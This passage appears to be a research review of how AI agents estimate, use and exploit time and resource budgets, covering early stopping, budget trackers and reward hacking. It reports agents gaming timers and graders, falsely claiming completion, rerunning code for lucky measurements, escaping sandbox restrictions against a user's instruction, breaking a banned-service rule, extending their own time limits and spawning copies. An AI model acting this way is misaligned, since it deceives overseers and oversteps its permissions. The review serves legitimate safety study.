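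The instruction asked for a full period of work, so an agent with nothing left to do could only stop early, invent more work or sleep. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko caution that neither sleeping nor stopping early is evidence that an agent is evading monitors. They want future work to test whether agents tell the user when they finish early or wait. That seems more useful than asking whether agents are evading monitors, since someone who asks for an hour of work may be paying for the machine while the agent sleeps.

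Requesting a longer running time usually didn't improve the results. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, yet the longer run scored higher on only 23% to 25% of tasks. It scored the same on nearly two-thirds and lower on roughly one in seven. Extra time shouldn't normally make the work worse, so many of the lower scores are probably due to chance, and chance presumably produced some of the higher scores too. Each agent made only one attempt per requested time, so the true benefit could be smaller than it looks.

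The requested time affected scores on some tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when the requested time was 15 minutes and 100% when it was 60. But keeping to the requested time and doing the task well are largely separate skills. On the tasks where all three agents had grades, Sol and Fable had similar averages (55.6% and 54.6%), even though Sol was on time nearly ten times as often. Astra averaged 61.9%.

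All of this comes from one wording of the instruction, with three agents from two companies at their highest reasoning effort.

### Guessing before and after the work

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked each agent how many minutes a task would take, then measured a separate run with no requested duration. All three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median running times were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol.

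| Agent | Forecasts that were too long | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8× |

Astra's forecasts of its running time were off by a factor of 2.9, although it could match a requested duration to within a factor of 1.18. It probably keeps to a duration by checking the clock as it works, without a good idea of how long the work will take.

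All three agents' forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the real running times. Sol's were about three times too long on average, so a harness could remove much of the error by dividing them by three. Older models' forecasts varied much less from task to task. In a preliminary study, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast around an hour and a half for most of the programs they had to rebuild, while GPT-5.5 actually took 17.5 minutes on average.

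Estimates made after a run were far better, as long as the transcript contained clues. The researchers took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked each agent how long it had taken, with less and less to go on:

1. The agent had a tool that reported elapsed time, and its estimates were almost exact.
2. It had only its usual tools.
3. It had no tools, but could still read its session.
4. It saw a reconstructed transcript of the session.
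5. It saw the same transcript without timestamps and other time cues.

Estimates changed little between the second and fourth conditions. In the last condition, Sol's typical error rose from 1.07× to 5.38×, while Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6×. That condition also removed the models' encrypted reasoning, so the missing time cues may not explain the whole increase. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from multiple-choice questions, and without those their errors were 1.7× and 1.4×.

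An agent's sense of elapsed time therefore seems to come mostly from reading its transcript. In another preliminary study, the number of visible events in a Claude Code transcript correlated slightly better with running time (0.91) than the agent's own report did (0.86). A harness that deletes old tool output to save context may also make the agent worse at estimating how long it has been running.

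### Knowing when a run is going to fail

To work within a budget, an agent must also judge how much work remains and whether it can still finish. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models: two Claude models, GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The models pushed boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, answered search questions, fixed software issues and managed a simulated warehouse.

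The researchers first recorded each run without enforcing a budget. They then replayed it to the same model one turn at a time, and at each turn asked the model to estimate a range for the resources it still needed or judge that success was impossible. Asking during the original run would have used tokens and mixed the resources used for estimating with those used for the task.

For a successful run, the model scored zero if its range missed the true remaining cost R. Otherwise it scored

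1 − (width of the range / R), or zero if that was negative

If 1,000 tokens remained, a guess of 800 to 1,200 would score 0.6, while a guess of 1,100 to 1,200 would score nothing.

Success at a task only weakly predicted accuracy in estimating its cost, with a correlation of about 0.35. The paper gives this figure in one place for how often the estimated ranges were right and in another for judgements of whether the task was feasible. Claude Opus 4.7 solved more of the software issues than GPT-5.2 Instant (71.9% versus 57.8%), but its ranges contained the true cost less often (30.3% versus 44.3%).

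The models were too optimistic in all 20 combinations of model and task. When their estimated ranges missed the actual value, the ranges were more often too low than too high. On runs that went on to fail, the models still predicted that success was feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last 20% of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

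This finding may be compatible with *AgentTime*, where agents expected their work to take longer than it did, because an agent could easily overestimate minutes and underestimate tokens at once. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for minutes before the work began, and a model may base that answer on how long people take. Lin and colleagues asked about tokens and other resources partway through, and used different models. Both errors could reduce checking. An agent that thinks it is short of time may skip a check it had time for, and one that underestimates the remaining work may reach its limit before it checks anything.

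Lin and colleagues still found a use for the estimates. Stopping each run the first time the model predicted that success was impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were largest for GPT-5.2, but it also made this prediction wrongly most often, at 6.6% of the points sampled from successful runs. Opus had the smallest savings and an error rate of 2.2%. On the search questions, stopping early would have saved almost nothing because the runs were short.

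Training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on Sokoban improved its yes-or-no judgement of whether it would succeed much more than its cost ranges. Imitating examples raised the accuracy of that judgement from 25.5% to about 90%, which suggests that the model mostly needed to learn how to express a judgement it could already make. Its ranges contained the true cost 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after imitation and reinforcement learning. Imitation alone could raise that above 90%, but with very wide ranges whose midpoints were off by 170%.

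Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage failed completely. The model either called everything impossible or wrote answers in an invalid format. The skill also transferred poorly, with models trained on one task keeping only 17% to 36% of their reward on another.

### Telling an agent its budget

A harness can at least tell the agent how much of its budget is left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Budget Tracker, which does this without any training by adding a short note after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining.

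Without the tracker, a search agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro barely searched more when its budget was larger. It made 13.8 searches per question with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100. It usually stopped because it judged that it had an answer or was stuck.

With the tracker and a budget of 10 searches and 10 page visits, the agent answered 12.8% of questions correctly on BrowseComp, which tests agents on facts that are hard to find online. Without the tracker, the agent scored 12.6% with ten times the budget. The agent with the tracker made 40% fewer searches and used a larger share of its calls to read full pages.

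Liu and colleagues found larger gains where agents were running into the limit. In these two tests, the budget covered all tool calls together:

| Task and model | Budget | Without tracker | With tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 calls | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 calls | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 calls | 36.8% | 55.4% |
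| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 calls | 63.0% | 70.0% |

With a cap of 50 calls, the tracked coding agent solved many more issues than the untracked one, though both used about 46 calls on average. Many of the untracked runs must have ended at or near the cap, and the tracked agent probably did better because it saved its last few calls for finishing and submitting. The paper doesn't break the coding runs down in enough detail to confirm this.

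Along with the numbers, the agent received instructions that advised searching broadly while at least 70% of the budget remained and, below 30%, making one focused query to check a single critical fact or finish the answer. We therefore can't tell from the gains what the count would do by itself. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) could check their tokens, computing power and time at any moment, but they left more than half of their API budgets unspent.

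The tracker's advice also reduces checking as the budget shrinks. That is reasonable for a trivia question, where a wrong answer does little harm. But an agent that is about to delete files may need its most careful check at the end, so it should keep some budget for it.

Liu and colleagues then built a larger system, BATS, which checks each proposed answer against every condition in the question. It then accepts the answer, continues or starts again on a different path, depending on the result and the remaining budget. On BrowseComp, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 12.6% to 24.6%. Much of the gain came from spending more, since BATS made about 87 searches per question instead of 14 and cost about $1.10 instead of 10 cents. But it also scored higher than a majority vote over many ordinary runs at a similar cost. In a version that stopped at the first answer to pass the check, removing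 the check lowered the score from 18.7% to 15.4%.

### Training an agent to watch the clock

Counting calls ignores how long each one takes. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, define an agent's time as the sum over all its turns of the time spent writing and the time spent waiting for tools. With a budget of B seconds, the number of turns an agent can take is roughly

N = B / (writing time + tool time)

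When tools are slow, an agent can think longer before each action without losing many turns. Suppose an agent has 600 seconds and writes for 5 seconds per turn (the numbers are invented). If its tools take 2 seconds per turn, it gets about 85 turns, and writing for twice as long would cut that to 50. If its tools take 50 seconds per turn, it gets about 11 turns, and writing for twice as long would cut that to 10.

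Ma and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added artificial delays to text adventure games. With no delay, a model with 8 billion parameters could beat one with 32 billion in the same amount of time because it took more turns. With delays of about 50 seconds, the larger model did best in every game.

They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to manage its time. It first imitated runs that had finished within their limits, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward based on its running time t and limit T:

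- 0, if it ran over the limit
- a small fixed reward f, if it finished in time with a wrong answer
- f + r + λ sin(π/2 × t/T), if it finished in time and earned a positive task reward r

The constant λ sets the weight of the last term, which rewards the agent for using its time. The sine in that term is 0.38 when the agent uses a quarter of the limit, 0.71 at half and 1 at the full limit. Most of the rewards in the previous section either penalize resource use or are neutral up to the budget, whereas this one makes a useful check more attractive as long as it fits within the limit.

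Ma and colleagues tested the model on mathematics and science questions. They gave it 75% of the time that an unrestricted answer had taken, along with a tool that reported elapsed time. The table gives the share of answers that finished in time:

| Training | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Imitation | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Imitation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
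| Imitation, then the time-based reward | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Imitation produced most of the gain. The time-based reward added a little on two of the benchmarks and nothing on the third. The AIME percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, so the reward's gain there may be only two questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which had no time limit, undid most of the improvement on AIME and all of it on MATH. An agent that has learned to manage its running time could lose that skill in later training that rewards only correct answers.

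Accuracy under the tight limit also rose, from 26.7% to 33.3% on AIME, from 20% to 36% on GPQA Diamond and from 42% to 52% on MATH. The trained model wrote noticeably longer reasoning when it had more time, while the length of the untrained Qwen models' reasoning hardly changed. As with Fable, access to a timer was not enough for a model to finish on time. The trained model used the timer on every question, but so did DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model without this training, which finished only 33.3% of its AIME answers in time.

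A reward for time used is the same whether an agent spends its last minutes checking its work or sleeping, so it could train agents to wait, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko saw Astra do. The trained model hadn't fully learned to wait. In one published example, it had 5.31 seconds to find the height of a cylinder, checked the timer twice and finished after 1.36 seconds. The sine term in the reward was then about 0.39, and waiting until the fifth second would have raised it to almost 1.

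## Why agents stop too early, and what happens when they persist

Agents often stop with most of their budget unspent, as Fable did on its longest requests in *AgentTime*. Raising the limit can't help an agent that ends the run itself, so a developer needs to know why it stopped. There are at least four possible causes:

| Cause | Typical sign | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief that the budget is nearly gone | The agent mentions running out of room when plenty is left | Show it a larger budget but keep the real one the same |
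| Habit from short training runs | Runs end at about the length of the training runs, whatever the budget | Train the same model on longer runs |
| Judgement that the task is done | The last message claims completion | Tell it what is missing and see whether it carries on |
| Giving up at an obstacle | The last actions are failed attempts | Remove the obstacle, or give it more reason to finish |

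The causes of early stopping can overlap. An agent that learned from short runs may also say it has finished, because its training runs ended that way. Changing a suspected cause and rerunning the agent is therefore better evidence of why it stopped than the agent's own explanation.

### Early endings on long benchmarks

In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) gave agents up to 24 hours for each of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle and told them to keep improving their scores for the whole period. Agents in two general-purpose harnesses, MLAB and OpenHands, still tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes. A third harness, AIDE, kept prompting the model to improve its score until time ran out or the model had produced 500 candidate solutions.

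With the same model, GPT-4o, AIDE won medals in 8.7% of attempts, OpenHands in 4.4% and MLAB in 0.8%. AIDE's developers built it for Kaggle competitions, though, so persistence may explain only part of its lead. Some runs also ended early by accident, when an agent overloaded the machine's memory or disk and crashed its own process.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, tested what happens when an agent can't stop. Their agents had 12 hours to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper, writing all the code from scratch. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often finished early, saying either that the work was complete or that it had hit a problem it couldn't solve. The researchers then built a second harness that removed the option to end the run. These are the average scores:

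| Model | Could end the run | Couldn't end the run |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The second harness also had new instructions to work piece by piece, and Starace and colleagues suspect that these suited OpenAI's models better than Claude. We can't tell how much o1 gained from the extra time alone. The gain may have been small, because o1's scores on a few of the papers mostly levelled off after the first hour. Tripling the limit to 36 hours raised its average score only to 26.0%.

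Newer models also stop early. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 10 hours and one graphics processor to train a small language model for a particular test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours. The researchers also tried 20-hour runs but abandoned them because agents often stopped well before 10 hours.

Within each harness, agents that ran for longer tended to score higher. When the researchers varied the time limit, though, Opus 4.5's score levelled off after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. Higher reasoning effort also made runs longer, but didn't always raise scores. GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 13.8% in 53 minutes to 17.8% in 99 minutes, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max fell from 19.7% in about four hours to 17.2% in five and a half.

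*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how much agents lose by stopping early. It covers 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Agents ended 66% of these runs themselves, after using a median of 32% of the budget. On FrontierSWE, a software benchmark with a 20-hour cap, 77% of runs ended before the cap, but the records don't show why.

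The researchers compared each run that ended early with other runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that moment and were still working. By the deadline, the runs that were still working had gained 4.8 more points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. They may have had more promising ideas to try, but closer matching on AutoLab gave similar or larger gains.

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long command-line tasks, 79% of unresolved runs ran out of time, so stopping early wasn't the main problem on that benchmark.

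### A wrong belief about the remaining context

The best-known case of a mistaken belief comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports Cognition's finding that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated that its context window was nearly full, it summarised its work, made quicker decisions and sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished, even with ample room left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. Developers call this behaviour "context anxiety".

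Cognition fixed this by switching on a mode with a one-million-token window but capping use at 200,000 tokens, the model's standard window. The model then worked normally. This is good evidence that it had held a wrong belief about how much room it had, because only its apparent room grew. But an agent that thinks it has 800,000 tokens left won't prepare for a cut-off at 200,000, so the harness has to intervene before then and save its work.

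Anthropic had the same problem with Sonnet 4.5 in its own harness for long coding jobs. Its engineers tried compaction, which summarises the earlier conversation so the same agent can continue, but the model still wrapped up early. They then cleared the context completely and started a fresh agent with a written handover of the work so far and the next steps. That solved the problem but added complexity, token use and delay. A later model, Opus 4.5, largely stopped wrapping up early without any help, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" for that model.

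A model can also misjudge how much room a task needs. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. All the puzzles fitted well within the models' output limits. When a model failed, a panel of other models read its reasoning and judged whether it had really tried or had given up because it thought it lacked room. Giving up accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's. The low figure for Sonnet 4.5 is compatible with Cognition's account, which describes the problem occurring when the model thought its context window was nearly full.

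After each attempt, the researchers asked the model how many tokens the solution had needed. The estimates were about 24% too high when the model had expressed concern about running out of room, and 19% too low otherwise. Attempts with these concerns were also 15 percentage points less accurate, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. But because the estimates came after the attempts, the difficulty could have led to a high estimate, rather than the high estimate leading the model to give up.

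Igbinedion and colleagues then trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on reasoning that had solved the puzzle without any worry about room. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on odd numbers:

| Disks | Worried about room, before | After | Solved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 28% | 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| 7 | 63% | 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

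The model was tested on 30 puzzles of each size, and at seven disks it solved only one more after training. Training nearly halved the worry expressed in its output at that size, but it still failed almost every time, so most of the attempts it used to abandon would probably have failed anyway. The choice of training examples also mattered, since a version trained on all correct solutions, including those that expressed worry, solved only 46.7% of the five-disk puzzles.

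### Habits from short runs

Web agents trained with a five-step cap learned to stop early, and a cap that rose from 10 to 30 steps during training worked better. In one task, Shen and colleagues asked an agent for the baking temperature of a well-reviewed apple pie. While the cap was low, the agent tended to keep retrying the first recipe it found, but once the cap had risen, it learned to return to the list and try others.

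The speed of the increase may matter too. Adding one step to the cap at each training iteration gave a success rate of 29.5% on WebArena, while multiplying the starting cap by the iteration number gave 32.25%. Starting from 10 steps, the multiplied cap reaches 30 by the third iteration, but the slower schedule reaches only 20 after ten iterations, so it never gave the agent the full 30 steps. The two success rates differ by fewer than two of the 62 test tasks.

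Persistence didn't help on every website. The agent with the rising cap completed 57% of tasks on a recipe site, compared with 26% for the agent with a fixed cap of 10. On GitHub it completed 45%, compared with 71% for the fixed-cap agent. The rising-cap agent sometimes left the site to search the web when the site's own filters would have been quicker.

Imitation can create a similar habit without any cap. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent on about 3,100 short demonstrations of single skills, such as filtering products with a slider. Its success rate on single-skill tasks on unfamiliar websites rose by 24.9 percentage points. But the agent also learned to keep its attempts short, like the demonstrations, and its new skills didn't automatically help with whole tasks.

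Pham-Dinh and colleagues responded by having an untrained copy of the model decide when the whole task was finished. This copy also planned the task and gave the trained agent one step at a time. The change raised success on whole tasks by 19.4 points on unfamiliar websites. Better stopping may explain only part of the gain, because the planner also broke each task into steps that the agent had practised.

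### Judging that the task is done

On AutoLab, few early stops seem to come from a wrong belief about time. When agents ended their own runs, they claimed completion in 87% of their final messages and mentioned the time in only 3%. Agents checked the clock in just 10% of all runs.

The agents tended to stop right after submitting a version for grading, whether or not it had improved their score. The last submission before a stop was a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other submissions in the same runs. A higher score didn't make them more likely to stop. They seem to have treated submitting their work as the end of the job, without considering how much better it could get.

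Agents can also overlook part of the job. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, nearly always after doing some of it. When the researchers supplied a verified route through each case, the share that Gemini 3.7 Flash fully completed rose from 29.8% to 91.5%. The model could carry out the steps but often didn't find out which ones the case needed. Raising the action limit would probably not have helped, since none of its incomplete runs had reached it.

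Agents stop too early more often on larger jobs. *SkillHorizon* (2026), which builds long tasks by combining smaller skills, counted the failed answers that agents submitted with less than a quarter of the work done and more than 60% of their allowance unused. These made up 2.4% of failed answers at the smallest workload and 47.5% at the largest.

An agent that says it has finished may not have judged the work to be complete. *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* suggests that a model may guess that its grader checks only superficially, set itself an easy test and stop as soon as it passes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks and on work that a program can't easily check. Models might do this because they expect superficial grading,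 but they might also just be overconfident.

Whatever the reason an agent stops too early, a separate evaluator can check its work. Anthropic found that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is mediocre, and that it is easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work. In one test, a single agent built a video-game maker, but the game didn't respond to the controls. A team of agents that included a planner and an evaluator built one that worked, at more than 20 times the cost.

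Asking an agent to reconsider takes much less compute than training it. Shen and colleagues prompted an untrained agent to pause and reconsider when it announced that it had finished. It changed its action about a quarter of the time, and success on WebArena rose from about 23% to at least 28%. Asking repeatedly sometimes led the agent to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

A harness can also start a fresh run whenever an agent quits and keep the best result. Zheng and colleagues tested this rule by replaying recorded runs. Within the same overall budget, it added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE by using time the agents had left over. Restarting agents that were still working but had stopped improving did no better than simpler rules that used the same amount of agent time.

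### Giving up at an obstacle

*Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming* describes a model that had to add an automatic check for type errors to a software project. The existing code had 258 type errors, so the check blocked the model's own change. The model did not fix the errors and presented the blocked change as proof that the check worked.

The researchers then added a note about grading to the instructions without changing the task, and agents gave up in this way less often. An agent that finishes the same task after such a note could already do it. The note may have given it a reason to make the effort, or may just have made clearer how much work the user expected.

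Training can also make quitting the better choice, as with the −1 penalty for overspending that seems to make agents hesitate near their limit. But when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction, the agent should quit.

### When agents don't give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model the company had trained to work by itself for very long periods. When earlier models ran into the limits of their sandbox, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

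In one case, a user told the model to share its results only inside the company, but the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then posted the result publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, so their results stayed inside the company, although they may not have stopped because of the user's instruction.

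OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that can pause a run and alert the user. The monitor reviews the whole run because each action can seem acceptable by itself. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

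Forgotten instructions may also explain a case that Rank and colleagues describe. Their rules banned agents from using a paid model service to generate training data. Early in its run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged the ban and switched to open data. Around the seventh hour, after its training had kept failing, it used the service anyway. The researchers think the rule had probably dropped out of its context by then. If the agent had stopped after the first few failures, it would have scored badly but not broken the rule.

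*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests how training could produce this kind of persistence. If a training environment has no user to return to, reporting a problem never earns a reward, so the agent may learn never to stop. The group baseline can also discourage stopping. With a pass/fail reward, a run that ends by honestly reporting an obstacle scores zero, so its advantage can never be positive. A run that gets around the obstacle can score 1, even by a prohibited method if the grader checks only the result.

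### When an early stop is a safeguard

An early stop can be a fault or a safeguard, depending largely on what the agent says about it. Suppose an agent needs a password it doesn't have. If it stops and says so, the user can supply the password or decide that the agent shouldn't have it. If it says the work is complete, the user may not notice the problem until something breaks. The two runs can be identical up to the last message, and a pass/fail grader would score both zero.

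The agents in *BABA-Bench* often reported that a case was complete when it wasn't. Some of the agents Starace and colleagues tested instead said they had hit a problem they couldn't solve. Those agents may have given up too soon, but anyone reading their messages would at least know that the work was unfinished and where to look.

Which remedy is safe also depends on why the agent stopped. If it declared an optimisation task finished with most of its budget left, it makes sense to restart it or refuse to let it stop. But if it stopped because it lacked permission, the same rule would push it to look for a way around the restriction. A harness can treat these cases differently only if the agent truthfully reports why it stopped.

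## Tampering with clocks and exploiting time limits

An agent that is short of time can work faster or submit what it has. It can also turn the limit to its advantage, and agents have done so in several ways:

| What the agent exploits | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule that ends the run | A robot learns to fall over early because every step costs it reward |
| The clock that measures the run | A coding agent alters the code that times its program |
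| The scoring of unfinished runs | An agent lets failing attempts time out because the trainer ignores them |

### Ending a run early or dragging it out

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and earns 20 for reaching a target 30 steps away. Walking there scores −10, while falling over on the first step ends the run with a score of −1, so the robot learns to fall. If each step earned a point instead, and reaching the target ended the run, the robot would get the highest score by never reaching it.

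Linear-Cost, a penalty that Lamb and colleagues tested, can have the same effect on a language-model agent. With a budget of 20 turns, it deducts 0.5 for a full attempt and 0.025 for quitting after one turn, so quitting gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below 47.5%.

A trainer who sets the rewards by hand can correct this with a larger reward for finishing. The problem is harder to spot when the software learns the reward, as Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), a study of agents that learn by imitating an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent gets more reward for moves that look like the expert's.

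Rewards stop when the run ends, which amounts to scoring every later step as zero. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so zero is the worst possible score and the agent gains by continuing. Another, log D, is never positive, so zero is the best possible score and the agent gains by ending the run.

Their example has three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes straight from start to middle to goal, while the agent turns back once along the way. A fully trained discriminator sets D to the expert's share of a move divided by the sum of both shares:

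| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of agent's moves | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 1/2 | 2/4 | 1/2 | 0.301 |
| Middle to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.477 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards use the formula −log(1 − D) with base-10 logarithms. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two routes earn:

- Direct: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77
- With one loop: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 0.301 + 0.99³ × 0.477 = 1.06

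The loop earns more than the direct route, even though turning back earns nothing, because the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. The direct route would earn more only if the reward for that move were less than about 0.01. If the rewards stayed fixed, an agent that circled forever would earn about 15.

The formula log D causes the opposite problem, because an agent can lose fewer points by ending a run early. In an invented example, a robot should walk for 1,000 steps. If it imitates the expert perfectly, D is 1/2 at every step and it loses 0.301 points each time, or 301 in total without discounting. A clumsy robot with a D of 0.01 loses 2 points per step, but only 20 in total if it falls after ten steps. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents also commonly ended runs early under a third formula, which can give positive or negative rewards. Early in training, the discriminator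 easily distinguishes the agent's moves from the expert's, so most of the rewards are negative.

They also tried a discriminator that had learned nothing and always output 0.5, so every step earned the same small reward. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, because falling over would have stopped the rewards. On robot-arm tasks that required speed, the never-negative reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

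The remedy is to also learn a reward for the steps after an episode ends. If the agent in the three-state example keeps earning 0.301 per step after reaching the goal, and the other rewards stay the same, the direct route earns 30.3 and the loop 30.0. With a learned reward for these steps, the robot arm learned quickly. This method learns the value of what follows a true end, while Pardo and colleagues' bootstrapping estimates what would have followed a cut-off. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that the method takes extra work, because trainers have to add artificial end states to each environment.

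Games provide well-known examples of agents that drag out a run. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, in *AI Finds A Way*. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, but the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored 20% more on average than human players. In a StarCraft II task, agents earned reward for damaging enemies, some of which had shields that grow back. The agents left those enemies alive, let their shields recover and attacked again.

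### Changing the limit

A language-model agent that can edit code may be able to edit its own time limit. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that proposes machine-learning ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making them faster. The paper reports that this happened "in some cases" but doesn't give a frequency.

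The system had very little sandboxing, and it got past other constraints without any apparent plan. In one run it launched copies of itself until someone had to step in. In another it saved a checkpoint after every training update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

In September 2026, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* described thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that had traded answers on a timed test. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation that found such agents trying to find out when their runs would end.

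### Altering the clock

When the score depends on speed, an agent can raise its score by making its work look faster than it is. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program returned an answer that the scorer had already computed and prevented the scorer from measuring the real running time, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

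In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), an agent had to make a matrix multiplication program four times faster. It made a superficial change to the program and edited the script that timed it. The paper attributes 4.7× of the reported 5.1× speedup to the edited script. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for graphics-processor code, found agents that replaced timing functions, hid work from the timer or reused an earlier answer in later timed runs.

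Reinforcement learning can directly teach a model to evade a timer. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a model to write faster programs, but the timer tracked only the main queue of work on the processor. The model learned to put work in other queues, which the timer didn't measure.

An agent can also exploit a clock that works correctly. Anthropic reports two cases in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, a test of how much the model could speed up language-model training, the model moved the computation outside the part of the program that the timer covered. The final scores exclude the trials that Anthropic's checks flagged.

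In the other case, a user asked Mythos to speed up some code. After it finished improving the code, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded 7.473, about two standard deviations lower, as a new best. If the timing errors follow a normal distribution, 100 reruns of unchanged code have about a 90% chance of producing at least one result that low.

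Most published rates cover all kinds of reward hacks, including clock tampering. Shetty and Jain (2025) used a language model to look for hacks on GSO, a benchmark that scores agents on how much they speed up software. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* covers live competitions to write code for graphics processors, where the scoring code was public.

| Source | Setting | Share with reward hacking |
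|---|---|---|
| METR | o3 on HCAST, a set of software tasks | 0.7% of runs |
| METR | o3 on one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | Every run |
| Shetty and Jain | Recent models on GSO | 30% of solutions on average |
| *KernelGuard* | Competition entries before its defences | 3.45% of submissions |

METR found hacking more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, which implies a rate of at least 30% on RE-Bench. METR suggests this may be because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the harness was different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of visible scoring code.

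### Letting failing runs time out

Masking truncated runs can also let an agent exploit a time limit. Zhou and colleagues showed that when a trainer leaves these runs out of both the policy and critic updates, training maximises the average reward of only the runs that finish. An agent could raise that average by letting its bad runs reach the limit.

Suppose that halfway through, 60% of an agent's runs have a 90% chance of success and the other 40% have a 20% chance (the numbers are invented). If the agent finishes all of them, its average reward is 0.62. If it lets the runs likely to fail time out, the average among finished runs rises to 0.90, but it solves fewer tasks. Truncation approached 100% in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, but that isn't evidence that the model was picking out the runs likely to fail.

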